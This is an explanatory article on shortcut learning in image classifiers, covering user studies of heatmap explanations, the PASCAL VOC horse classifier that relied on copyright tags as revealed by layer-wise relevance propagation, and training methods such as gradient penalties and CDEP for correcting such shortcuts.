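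This is much stronger evidence that heatmaps can help people recognise a background shortcut than the students' answers were. Like the original, it also shows that people can partly work out the rule from examples alone, since even participants without explanations scored above 50%. But none of the six methods reliably helped participants with a harder task, predicting when an ordinary ImageNet classifier would confuse kit foxes and red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image influences the model, but not what the model responds to there. The location is enough to identify snow as the shortcut, but it helps little when the heatmaps highlight both animals' ears.

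Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, repeated the design with 465 participants across three tasks. They compared their method with ACE and CRAFT, two older methods that also explain a model through recurring visual concepts instead of a single heatmap. *CRAFT* (2022) had already used the husky and wolf task in its evaluation. As part of producing an explanation, VisionLogic blurs a region of the photograph and accepts that region only if blurring it switches off an internal feature behind the prediction.

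| Husky and wolf task, Geng and colleagues | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 65.7% | 68.6% | 70.3% |
| Uninformative control | 55.3% | 63.6% | 70.0% |
| ACE | 60.4% | 71.1% | 74.6% |
| CRAFT | 55.5% | 60.8% | 65.3% |
| VisionLogic | 74.8% | 90.0% | 91.0% |

VisionLogic's advantage over each of the other four groups was statistically significant. The group shown CRAFT's explanations predicted the model's output less accurately than people who had seen no explanation, even though the shortcut was something as obvious as snow. On the two foxes, no method did better than no explanation, as in the earlier study.

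Participants in experiments of this kind know they must work out the model's rule, but a developer deciding whether to release a classifier may have no reason to look for one. Adebayo and colleagues tested something closer to the developer's situation with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of the classifiers were normal and others relied on a planted shortcut. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts but not the other.

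| Median rating | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Heatmaps made unwarned participants more hesitant about the shortcut models, but their ratings only reached the middle of the scale. The only participants who clearly rejected these models were those who had been warned and saw TCAV scores. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user names, so users can only test for a shortcut they have already thought of.

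People may not change their decisions even when an explanation highlights an irrelevant feature. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial in which hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with help from AI models, some of them systematically biased. The biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73.0%. When clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference between the two drops was small enough to be chance. Ribeiro and colleagues had directly asked their students how the classifier told the animals apart, whereas the clinicians were diagnosing patients.

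## The horse classifier that read copyright tags

The wolf classifier's makers chose photographs that would teach it to detect snow. A horse classifier learned a similar shortcut from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 pictures that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers, though nobody had chosen its horse photographs for that purpose. About a fifth of them have a copyright tag, a small line of text naming the photographer or a website, at the bottom or bottom left. The classifier, built using a published method, learned to treat this tag as evidence of a horse. It scored almost as well on horses as a deep neural network that appeared to rely on the animal itself.

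*Analyzing Classifiers* first described the tag in a December 2015 preprint by Bach, Montavon and colleagues. The conference version, by Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, followed in 2016. (Sebastian Bach and Sebastian Lapuschkin are the same researcher.) Lapuschkin and colleagues added further tests in their 2019 paper on Clever Hans predictors. All three papers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to find which pixels the classifiers relied on.

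### How LRP divides a score among the inputs

Each unit j in a neural network adds up contributions from the units in the layer below. Unit i contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, where xᵢ is its output and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j. The total, zⱼ, also includes a constant called the bias. LRP sends the classifier's output f(x) for an image x back through the same connections to the pixels. A unit's relevance is its share of that output.

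The conservation rule requires every layer to have the same total relevance:

f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ = … = Σₚ Rₚ

Here Rⱼ and Rᵢ are the relevances of units in two neighbouring layers, and Rₚ is the relevance of pixel p. This rule alone does not produce a sensible heatmap, since giving every pixel an equal share would satisfy it. Bach and colleagues therefore also tied each share to what the unit contributed when the network made its prediction:

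Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Rᵢ←ⱼ is the relevance that unit i receives from unit j. A unit that feeds several others receives a share from each, and its relevance is the sum of those shares.

This basic rule fails when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose unit j has a relevance of 4 and receives contributions of 6 and −5.99, which total 0.01. The two shares are then 2,400 and −2,396, which still add up to 4 but would obscure everything else in the heatmap.

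The epsilon rule prevents this by moving the divisor away from zero:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

With ε = 1, the shares in the example shrink to about 23.8 and −23.7. The alpha-beta rule instead divides the positive and negative contributions separately, so that they cannot cancel:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, where α − β = 1

The plus and minus signs mark positive and negative contributions and their totals. A larger β gives more weight to evidence against the class.

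The rules are easiest to compare on a single unit with two inputs and no bias. In this example, the first input contributes +6 and the second −2, so the unit's output is 4. That output is the relevance each rule divides between the two inputs.

| Rule | First input (+6) | Second input (−2) | Total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6.00 | −2.00 | 4.00 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 4.80 | −1.60 | 3.20 |
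| Epsilon, ε = 100 | 0.23 | −0.08 | 0.15 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 8.00 | −4.00 | 4.00 |

With ε = 1, the first input receives 6/5 of the relevance instead of 6/4, and the second receives −2/5 instead of −2/4. Together they receive 3.2, so a fifth of the relevance is lost. With ε = 100, 96% is lost. Biases absorb relevance similarly.

Under the epsilon rule, the first input's share is still three times the size of the second's, so the heatmap for this one unit would have the same pattern in paler colours. Across a whole network, though, the epsilon rule also changes the pattern, because it removes a larger fraction of the relevance from units with small totals. The alpha-beta rule preserves the total here but changes the split. Depending on α and β, the second input either has no relevance or counts strongly against the prediction.

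### From a Fisher vector back to the pixels

The classifier that learned the tag was a Fisher vector classifier, a type that was among the best for images before deep networks overtook it. It summarises the local textures of a picture in one very long list of numbers and then applies a linear classifier. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Resize the picture so that neither side is longer than 480 pixels, and convert it to shades of grey.
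2. Compute SIFT descriptors at closely spaced points and at four sizes. A SIFT descriptor records the strength and direction of brightness changes in a small square patch. It consists of 128 numbers, which the procedure then compresses to 80.
3. Compare each descriptor with 256 typical kinds of patch. A Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a set of overlapping clusters, has learned these from the training pictures.
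4. For each kind of patch, record how far the picture's descriptors deviate from the typical one, both in their average and in their spread.
5. Do this separately for eight regions (the whole picture, three strips and four quarters) and join the results into one vector of roughly 330,000 numbers.
6. Multiply each number by a learned weight and add up the results. Each of the 20 classes has its own set of weights, and a score above zero means that the object is present.

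This design is unusually well suited to detecting a copyright tag. The bottom-left quarter has its own block of numbers, so the classifier can give a texture heavy weight there and none elsewhere. Small lettering also contains many of the sharp brightness changes that SIFT descriptors record.

LRP can run the procedure backwards because each step combines contributions from the one before. The relevance of an entry in the Fisher vector is its value times its weight, plus an equal share of the classifier's constant. LRP then divides each entry's relevance among the descriptors that contributed to it. Bach and colleagues had already done this for related classifiers whose contributions were mostly positive. Fisher vector entries are deviations, so contributions can have either sign and can nearly cancel. The extension uses the epsilon rule for this reason. LRP then spreads each descriptor's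 relevance evenly over all the pixels in its patch, because the descriptor does not record individual pixels.

Bach and colleagues found that ε = 100 produced the best heatmaps for the horse classifier even though it violates conservation, meaning the pixel scores need not add up to the classifier's output. The heatmaps are also coarse because they cannot show anything finer than a patch, which is between 16 and 40 pixels wide. In *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016) later sharpened them by dividing each patch into its 16 cells. One of the sharper heatmaps showed that the classifier had responded to black pebbles in the snow as well as to the eyes of the dog beside them.

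Lapuschkin and colleagues checked whether the heatmaps reflected the classifier's behaviour by replacing a picture's descriptors with randomly generated ones, starting with those LRP scored highest. The classifier's score fell faster than when they replaced descriptors in random order. This is a weak test, but a heatmap unrelated to the classifier would have failed it.

### A good score from the wrong corner

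The researchers compared the Fisher vector classifier with a deep network on the VOC 2007 test pictures. They measured both by average precision, which is 100% for a class when the classifier scores every picture containing the object higher than every picture without it.

On horses, the Fisher vector classifier scored 80.45% and the network 81.60%. Horses were the Fisher vector classifier's fourth-best class, far above its mean of 59.99% over all 20. (A caption in the 2016 paper gives the mean as 55.99%, but the 20 scores above it average 59.99%, as the preprint states.) On sheep, the network led by almost 25 percentage points. Someone comparing the horse scores would have concluded that the older method had learned to recognize horses about as well as the newer one.

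In the heatmaps for a photograph of a horse and rider, the network's relevance was on the horse and rider, while almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's was in the bottom-left corner, where the researchers found a copyright tag. They averaged the heatmaps for a random sample of horse pictures, and the same corner stood out. Averaging had revealed little about ships, but it worked here because the tag stays in roughly the same position.

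The LRP heatmap was too coarse to show lettering. It only highlighted a corner of the image that should have been irrelevant to classifying horses, and the researchers had to identify the tag themselves. Recognising the problem was then as easy as with the snow, because the tag was legible and obviously not part of a horse.

The tag had been visible in the pictures since 2007, but neither the organisers of the PASCAL VOC competition nor its participants noticed it. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the collection's makers had gathered the pictures automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse photographs very often had a watermark. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the people who checked the pictures overlooked the corners because they were looking for the objects they expected. The ordinary test could not reveal the classifier's reliance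 on the tag either, since about a fifth of the horse pictures in both the training and the test data had it.

Four fifths of the horse pictures did not have the tag, so a classifier that relied on the tag alone could not have scored near 80%. Many of the untagged pictures came from show-jumping events, and LRP showed that the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles as evidence of a horse. When the researchers later clustered the heatmaps for the whole class, they found separate strategies that relied on the tag, the hurdles, and the horse with its rider.

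### Removing the tag and adding it to a car

The heatmaps suggested that the Fisher vector classifier depended on the tag, and intervention tests confirmed it. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the classifier no longer detected a horse, and the strong relevance in the corner disappeared. The same edit hardly changed the network's prediction or heatmap. This comparison matters because editing a photograph can leave traces that disturb a classifier.

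Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested the opposite change by adding the tag to a picture they had made of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse in the original picture but detected one in the tagged version. The paper's main text describes this as a change from "car" to "horse".

If a prediction fails after the tag is removed, the tag was necessary for that picture, but it may have worked only in combination with the horse. Adding the tag to the car picture showed that the classifier could predict "horse" with no horse present.

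The meadow background weakens the car test. Horses often stand on grass, so the meadow may have brought the picture close to the threshold, leaving the tag to add only a little. The meadow alone was not enough, but putting the same tag on a car in a city street would have been a harder test. Editing individual pictures also can't measure how much of the 80.45% average precision depended on the tag. That would require removing the tag from every test picture and recalculating the average precision.

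Even so, the evidence is stronger than in the earlier cases. The newsgroup headers were a known problem before LIME, and the makers of the wolf classifier had chosen the snowy backgrounds deliberately. Here, an attribution method led researchers to a shortcut that had gone unnoticed in a widely used benchmark, and they could then change the classifier's answer by adding or deleting the copyright tag. The classifier was also an ordinary one. Lapuschkin and colleagues obtained a mean score close to the 61.69% originally published for the same method on the same test.

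### Boats without water

The Fisher vector classifier scored 70.88% on boats, compared with 77.20% for the network. Most of the relevance in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps was on the water below the boat, while most of the network's was on the boat. The averaged heatmaps showed the same pattern, with the Fisher vector classifier's relevance concentrated along the bottom of the picture.

Some boats counted as evidence against the class "boat". In pictures of sailing boats in front of the horizon, Lapuschkin and colleagues found negative relevance on the boats and strong positive relevance on the water. An unbroken horizon also counted as evidence for the class, so a boat that hid part of the horizon or the water removed some of that evidence. A person standing in front of the water had the same effect, although people appear in almost a third of the boat pictures.

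The researchers also gave both classifiers a picture of a shipwreck on land. The network still found evidence of a boat in the wreck's outline, but the Fisher vector classifier found strong evidence against a boat and predicted an aeroplane. This fits the heatmaps, although the lack of water is not the only way the picture differs from most boat pictures.

Water is a better cue for boats than a copyright tag is for horses, because boats also float on water outside the photograph collection. A classifier that relies on water may work well on holiday pictures but fail on pictures of boats in dry dock. The tag is linked to horses only because of the habits of the photographers whose pictures were collected, so a classifier that relies on it could fail on any other set of horse photographs.

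### A measure of background use that missed the tag

Looking at heatmaps one by one is slow, so the researchers also tried to measure how much each classifier used the background. PASCAL VOC includes a bounding box for every object, a rectangle that people drew tightly around it. The outside-inside relevance ratio compares the average relevance of a pixel outside the box with that of a pixel inside it:

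μ = [ (1/|P_out|) · Σ R_q ] / [ (1/|P_in|) · Σ R_p ]

P_out is the set of pixels outside the box, and q is a pixel in that set. P_in is the set of pixels inside the box, and p is a pixel in that set. The 2019 paper counts only pixels with positive relevance. A ratio of 1 means a background pixel is, on average, as relevant as a pixel in the box. The researchers averaged the ratio over all the pictures of a class.

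| Class | Average precision, Fisher | Average precision, network | Ratio, Fisher | Ratio, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Bird | 45.90% | 80.77% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Sofa | 49.31% | 49.48% | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Car | 80.96% | 86.30% | 0.17 | 0.21 |
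| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 71.76% | 0.43 | 0.30 |

(The 2016 paper gives the network's mean average precision as 72.12%, slightly more than its own figures average.)

The ratio clearly flags boats, and it also flags aeroplanes, which the Fisher vector classifier recognised partly by the sky. It does not flag horses, whose ratio for that classifier is slightly below the mean and only the eighth highest of the 20 classes. Horses also rank joint eighth for the network, which did not respond to the tag. Anyone using the ratio to choose which classes to inspect would have looked at boats, aeroplanes, birds, sofas, chairs, potted plants and dining tables before horses.

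A moderate average can hide heavy use of a tag in a minority of pictures. In a hypothetical picture, the horse's box covers half the area, 60% of the relevance is on the horse, and 40% is on the tag. If the ratio counts all the pixels, it is 40/60, or 0.67, which is still far below the average for boats. If a fifth of the horse pictures were like this one and the others had a ratio of 0.33, the class would average 0.40, the published figure. The real pictures may have reached 0.40 in some other way.

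The ratio also measures only where the relevance is, not whether the classifier should rely on what is there. The Fisher vector classifier has a low ratio for sheep because it responds to the texture of wool, which is inside the box. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, it ignores the exact shape of the animal, so a woollen blanket might well confuse it. Conversely, a tight box around a horse leaves out much of the rider, so relevance on the rider counts as background, just as it does on a copyright tag.

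### Whether depth protected the network

*Analyzing Classifiers* argued from the comparison that the Fisher vector classifier used context to make up for its lack of depth, while deep networks based their decisions on the object and ignored the context. It attributed the difference to the network's higher accuracy and its training on many tasks at once.

The experiment cannot show that depth made the difference, because the two classifiers also had different training data. The Fisher vector classifier learned only from VOC 2007 training pictures. The network first learned 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a far larger collection, and then adapted to the 20 PASCAL classes using VOC 2012 pictures. One of the ImageNet classes is "sorrel", a chestnut-coloured horse, so the network could recognise horses before it saw any PASCAL picture. If the tag was less common in the 2012 pictures, the network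 also had less opportunity to learn it.

The classifiers also received the pictures in different forms. The Fisher vector classifier used pictures up to 480 pixels long, while the researchers shrank the network's pictures to 256 pixels, which would make small lettering harder to detect. They trained the network on ten cropped versions of each picture, five of them mirror images. Mirroring moved the tag to the other side and reversed its letters, and some crops cut off part of the corner. Any of these differences could have made the tag less useful to the network, however many layers it had.

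By 2019 the group had largely changed its explanation. Lapuschkin and colleagues attributed the Fisher vector classifier's behaviour to how it divided the picture into regions and to its small training set, which lacked variety. They attributed the network's behaviour to what it had learned from ImageNet. This explanation is more plausible than depth alone, but it was made after the fact, and testing it would require training both kinds of classifier on the same pictures.

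The published ratios do not support the claim that the network ignored context, either. In eight of the 20 classes, including chairs, sofas, trains and people, the network's ratio was higher than the Fisher vector classifier's. Living-room objects often appear together, and the 2019 paper suggests that the network therefore used features of one to recognise another. The ratios are only roughly comparable, because the researchers used different LRP rules for the two classifiers and the Fisher heatmaps spread relevance over whole patches. The group later discovered that the network also used a shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes by the padding added to make their pictures square.

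A comparison of deep networks supports the idea about depth somewhat better. Lapuschkin and colleagues calculated the ratio for several networks trained on ImageNet. GoogleNet, which was deeper and more accurate than the reference network, used much less context. But the networks also had different types of layers, and the researchers left separating these effects to later work.

Later experiments found that deep networks can also learn to use the copyright tag to recognize horses. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) trained VGG16, a deep image network, on VOC 2007 and explained its predictions with a version of LRP that produces a range of heatmaps for each picture instead of one. The tag had high relevance even in the 5th-percentile heatmap, where a pixel scores highly only if it does so in nearly all the heatmaps. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) reports the same result for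 two horse pictures, with high relevance on the rider as well.

*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) found the tag with another kind of deep model, one that learns what normal pictures look like and flags departures from them. The researchers treated ImageNet pictures as normal and PASCAL horses as anomalies. The model gave high scores to the tags in the lower-left corner and to bars, grids and fences. Here the tag helped to distinguish two photograph collections, a slightly different task from recognising horses. All three papers provide evidence from heatmaps rather than intervention tests, but together they make it unlikely that depth alone prevents a network from learning the tag.

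Pre-training on ImageNet does not generally protect classifiers from relying on watermarks, because ImageNet has them too. Many of its pictures of cartons have Chinese characters printed across them, and *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a VGG16 network that uses these characters to predict "carton". The pictures often have a web address or a date in the bottom-right corner as well, but the paper considers networks unlikely to learn those, since the corners are usually cropped out when the pictures are prepared. *Mark My Words* (2023) tested 20 networks trained on ImageNet by comparing their outputs on pictures with and without watermarks. Several had internal features that distinguished the two almost perfectly. The paper suggests that this sensitivity could explain an earlier result by Li and colleagues, who added transparent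 Chinese watermarks to ImageNet's validation pictures and found that performance fell by 10.6% on average.

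## Training a model to be right for the right reasons

Lapuschkin and colleagues showed that the horse classifier relied on the copyright tag, but they did not offer a way to correct it. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) proposed correcting such models by changing the training procedure rather than the data. A person marks the parts of each input that should not matter, and training penalises the model for being sensitive to them.

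The marks add information that the labels lack about which features are relevant. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that relevance depends on the task. Someone sorting birds by habitat would want the model to use the background, even though the images and labels could be the same as in a task where the background is irrelevant.

The master's thesis *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) illustrates why models need to be right for the right reasons, using models that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A model made of readable rules learned that asthma lowers the risk. This was true of the hospital data because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, but acting on the rule would have endangered those patients. After noticing the rule, the researchers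 decided not to use a more accurate neural network for the same task. Ross wanted a way to keep the network and remove the bad rule.

### The three-part loss

Training adjusts a model's weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Ross and colleagues built theirs from three terms:

L = (right answers) + λ₁ · (right reasons) + λ₂ · (small weights)

Right answers = −Σₙ Σₖ y_nk · log(ŷ_nk)

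Right reasons = Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log(ŷ_nk))²

Small weights = Σᵢ θᵢ²

The right-answers term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. ŷ_nk is the probability the model gives class k on example n, and y_nk is 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise. The term is near zero when the model gives the correct class a probability near 1, and grows quickly as that probability falls.

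The new right-reasons term uses a mask A, which has a 1 wherever input d should be irrelevant in example n and a 0 elsewhere. The term takes the input gradient of the log probabilities, keeps only the entries where A is 1, squares them and adds them up. The last term is weight decay, which discourages large weights θ and so tends to make the model's output vary more smoothly. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

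Ross and colleagues decided against a loss that rewarded large gradients on the relevant inputs, because even a relevant input should have a small gradient when the example is far from the boundary between two classes. Nobody knows in advance how large that gradient should be, whereas the gradient on an irrelevant input should be zero.

If the mask contains only zeros, the right-reasons term disappears and training proceeds as usual. If it contains only ones, the model learns to have small gradients everywhere. Drucker and Le Cun found in 1992 that this can improve performance on new data. Developers can also mask only some of the examples.

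Ross and colleagues penalized the model for relying on masked inputs rather than simply deleting them, because people draw masks imprecisely and a penalty still lets the model use a wrongly masked input if it helps its predictions enough.

The method penalises gradients rather than LIME's weights mainly because gradients are faster to compute. Explanations have to be recomputed throughout training as the model changes. On images of handwritten digits, one LIME explanation took 1.54 seconds, compared with 0.000045 seconds for one input gradient.

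### The penalty for a single input

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see in a logistic model with two classes and one input x, which the mask marks as irrelevant. The model gives the first class the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), where w is its only weight. With respect to x, the gradient of log p is w(1 − p), and the gradient of log(1 − p) is −wp. The loss squares their sum, w(1 − 2p). The table shows the result for w = 2.

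| Probability p | Gradient of p itself | Penalised gradient, w(1 − 2p) | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.42 | −0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.18 | −1.60 | 2.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | −1.96 | 3.84 |

As the model becomes more confident, the gradient of the predicted probability p shrinks almost to zero, so penalising it would hardly affect confident predictions. Ross and colleagues penalise the gradient of the log probabilities, which grows as confidence increases. They chose log probabilities because these worked best in practice.

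However, the penalty is zero for any w at p = 0.5, even though p is most sensitive to x there. Training can therefore lower the penalty either by shrinking w or by making the model less certain. Cross-entropy discourages uncertainty, so if the model also has an unmasked input that predicts the label, shifting the weight to that input usually gives the lowest total loss.

### Tests with planted shortcuts

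Ross and colleagues first tested the loss on images of 5 × 5 pixels, with each pixel in one of four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels all matched and the three pixels in the middle of the top row were all different. In the other class, neither was true. A network could use either rule to tell the classes apart, but with ordinary training it learned the corner rule every time.

When the researchers masked the corners, the network switched to the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 masked examples, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included them. With intermediate numbers of masks or weaker penalties, the network used a mixture of the two rules.

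Masks also reduced the amount of data the network needed. When masks covered everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. But masking the corners made learning harder until there was enough data, perhaps because the top-row rule is more complicated.

The best-known test is Decoy MNIST. Ross and colleagues made it by adding a grey swatch of 4 × 4 pixels to a randomly chosen corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training images, the swatch had the shade 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so a 0 had a shade of 255 and a 9 had a shade of 30. In the test images, the shade was random.

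On plain MNIST, their small network scored 98% in training and 96% in testing. On Decoy MNIST, it scored 99.6% in training but only 55% in testing. After the researchers masked the swatches, test accuracy returned to its plain MNIST level.

The third dataset, Iris-Cancer, combined measurements of iris flowers and breast tumours. It had 100 examples and 34 features, four of them from the flowers. The network averaged 92% accuracy over 350 random splits, but 81% when the researchers removed the flower features from the test set. When they masked those features in training, its accuracy was almost the same whether or not the test set included them.

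Iris-Cancer also shows why the choice of explanation method matters. Input gradients revealed that the network relied on the flower features, whereas LIME marked only one feature as important, and it came from the tumour data. A developer who used LIME would therefore not have known what to mask. Ross and colleagues suggest that such data may be unusually hard for LIME, which works best when it can switch off a few meaningful parts of the input.

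These results show that the penalty can remove a shortcut when someone knows exactly where it is. The researchers had planted the shortcuts in Decoy MNIST and Iris-Cancer themselves, so their masks were exact.

### Setting the strength of the penalty

Developers normally choose a constant such as λ₁ by training several models and keeping the one that is most accurate on a validation set, which is data held back for this purpose. This doesn't work if the validation set contains the same shortcut as the training data. On Decoy MNIST, if the validation swatches followed the training rule, they would help the uncorrected network there too, so a model with little or no penalty would probably score best.

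Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the right-answers and right-reasons terms are about equal in size. In their experiments, this setting gave the highest test accuracy, and making λ₁ ten times larger or smaller made little difference. When λ₁ was far too large, the model ignored the labels and did no better than chance.

Developers can apply this rule without shortcut-free data, but Ross and colleagues needed test images with random swatches to confirm that it worked. A developer with an ordinary dataset has no such images. Delzer and Bender found, when they tried to choose between corrected models, that even having a few examples where the shortcut fails may not be enough.

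### Finding other explanations without a mask

Sometimes nobody knows which inputs to mask. For this situation, Ross and colleagues proposed "find-another-explanation", which trains a series of models that have to rely on different inputs:

1. Train a model without a mask.
2. Compute its input gradients on every training example, and mask each input whose gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest one for that example. This usually covers 2–5% of the inputs.
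3. Train a new model with this mask.
4. Add the new model's largest gradients to the mask and repeat, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

An expert then examines the models' explanations and chooses the model with the best reasons. On the colour images, the first model used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had no useful rule left, and it had low accuracy and noisy explanations. On Decoy MNIST, the second model already matched the accuracy on plain MNIST, although nobody had marked the swatches as irrelevant.

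On Iris-Cancer, the later models were less accurate in training but more accurate on test data without the flower features. A developer who chose a model by its training accuracy would have chosen the wrong one, so the expert's judgement is essential.

When λ₁ was too high, the method became erratic on Decoy MNIST, and by the last round some predictions depended on the swatches again. This was probably because the mask had grown to cover much of the digit as well. The penalty only discourages the use of masked inputs, so once all the useful inputs are masked, it no longer steers the model away from the swatches. On the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable from round to round.

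*Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* (2018) replaced the series with a group of models trained together. Its loss penalizes the models when their input gradients are not orthogonal (at right angles), so a small change to the input that strongly affects one model has little effect on the others. In three sets of experiments on data built to contain several simple rules, the procedure recovered the rules, while ordinary training mixed them together. The paper leaves open what happens when the number of rules is unknown, or when some rules predict the label only partly.

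However, comparing input gradients doesn't reliably show whether two classifiers rely on different reasons. *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (2022) gives a counterexample in which two hidden factors jointly determine the input. The ideal classifier for each factor ignores the other factor completely, yet the two classifiers' input gradients are generally not orthogonal. A rule requiring orthogonal input gradients would therefore penalise the pair of models that a developer wants.

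### Asking people for reasons

Researchers had trained classifiers on human-provided reasons before 2017. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked people to highlight the phrases that made a film review positive or negative. For each highlighted phrase, they made a copy of the review without it. They then trained a support vector machine to classify the original with higher confidence than the copy, by at least a set margin.

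With the largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Labelling a review and highlighting phrases in it took three of the four annotators roughly twice as long as labelling alone, and took the fourth even longer. The annotators marked relevant evidence, whereas Ross and colleagues' masks mark irrelevant inputs. The test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so the gain does not show that the classifier had stopped using shortcuts.

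*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) introduced CAIPI, a method that involves a user in training. CAIPI chooses an example and shows the user the model's prediction with a LIME explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the user corrects the label. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user marks that part. CAIPI then adds copies of the example to the training data, keeping the label but randomising the marked part, and retrains the model.

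The altered copies make the marked part useless for predicting the label. This method works with any classifier, while Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty needs one with gradients. Teso and Kersting tested the copies on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, after adding grey swatches like those in Decoy MNIST. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one altered copy of each image, and about 85% with three or five. The gradient penalty also reached 85%.

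In this experiment, a program played the user and marked every swatch correctly. Teso and Kersting also tried corrections on the 5 × 5 colour images, with two support vector machines. The corrections had little effect on the version that tends to spread its weight over many features, but clearly changed the rule learned by the version that favours a few.

In a study of trust, seventeen students watched a simulated model learn to classify tiny black-and-white images by a rule the students already knew. Without explanations, 35% believed the model had learned the correct rule. This rose to 65% when the explanations came to match the rule and fell to 12% when they did not, although the predictions were the same in all three cases.

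All the students saw the three versions in the same order, which may have influenced their answers. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues therefore redesigned the study in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), randomly assigning each of 106 people to one version. The model's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% in every version. People's trust that it had learned the right rule rose significantly if they saw no explanations or correct ones, but not if the explanations came to show a wrong rule. People can evidently withhold trust from a model that is right for the wrong reasons, at least when they already know the right reason.

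### Shortcuts that a mask cannot separate

A mask on the input works only if the shortcut and the real evidence are in different places. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, tested a case where they overlap. In their ColorMNIST data, each digit had its own colour in training, and the colours were inverted in the test set. The coloured pixels also form the digit's shape, so masking them would hide both the colour and the shape.

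Contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP) uses a different kind of explanation, contextual decomposition, which splits a network's output into the contribution of a chosen group of inputs and that of everything else. CDEP penalises the difference between the group's contribution and a target set by the user, which is zero for a group that should not matter. For ColorMNIST, the researchers penalised the contributions of single pixels, which can carry colour but not shape.

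| Test accuracy, Rieger and colleagues | No correction | Gradient penalty | CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | 0.2% | 0.2% | 31.0% |
| Decoy MNIST | 60.1% | 99.0% | 97.2% |

Guessing would score 10% on either test. Only CDEP beat that on ColorMNIST, but its 31% is still a poor score for reading digits. On Decoy MNIST, where the swatch has its own pixels, the gradient penalty did at least as well as CDEP.

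Rieger and colleagues also planted shortcuts in brief film reviews. When one added word marked the positive reviews and another marked the negative ones, CDEP raised accuracy on unbiased reviews from 56.6% to 75.4%. When the words "he" and "she" revealed the label, it raised accuracy on reviews containing them from 64.2% to 78.0%.

Their most practical test used photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). About half of its harmless lesions have a coloured patch beside them, and none of the cancerous ones do, so a network can learn that a patch means "harmless". A program found the patches by looking for areas whose colour differed from typical white skin. This avoided drawing masks by hand, but it might not work as well for other skin tones.

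The researchers tested the networks on photographs without patches and measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen cancerous lesion above a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC was 0.87 without correction and 0.89 with CDEP. Leaving the photographs with patches out of the training data gave 0.88, so CDEP, the more complicated method, improved on this by only 0.01.

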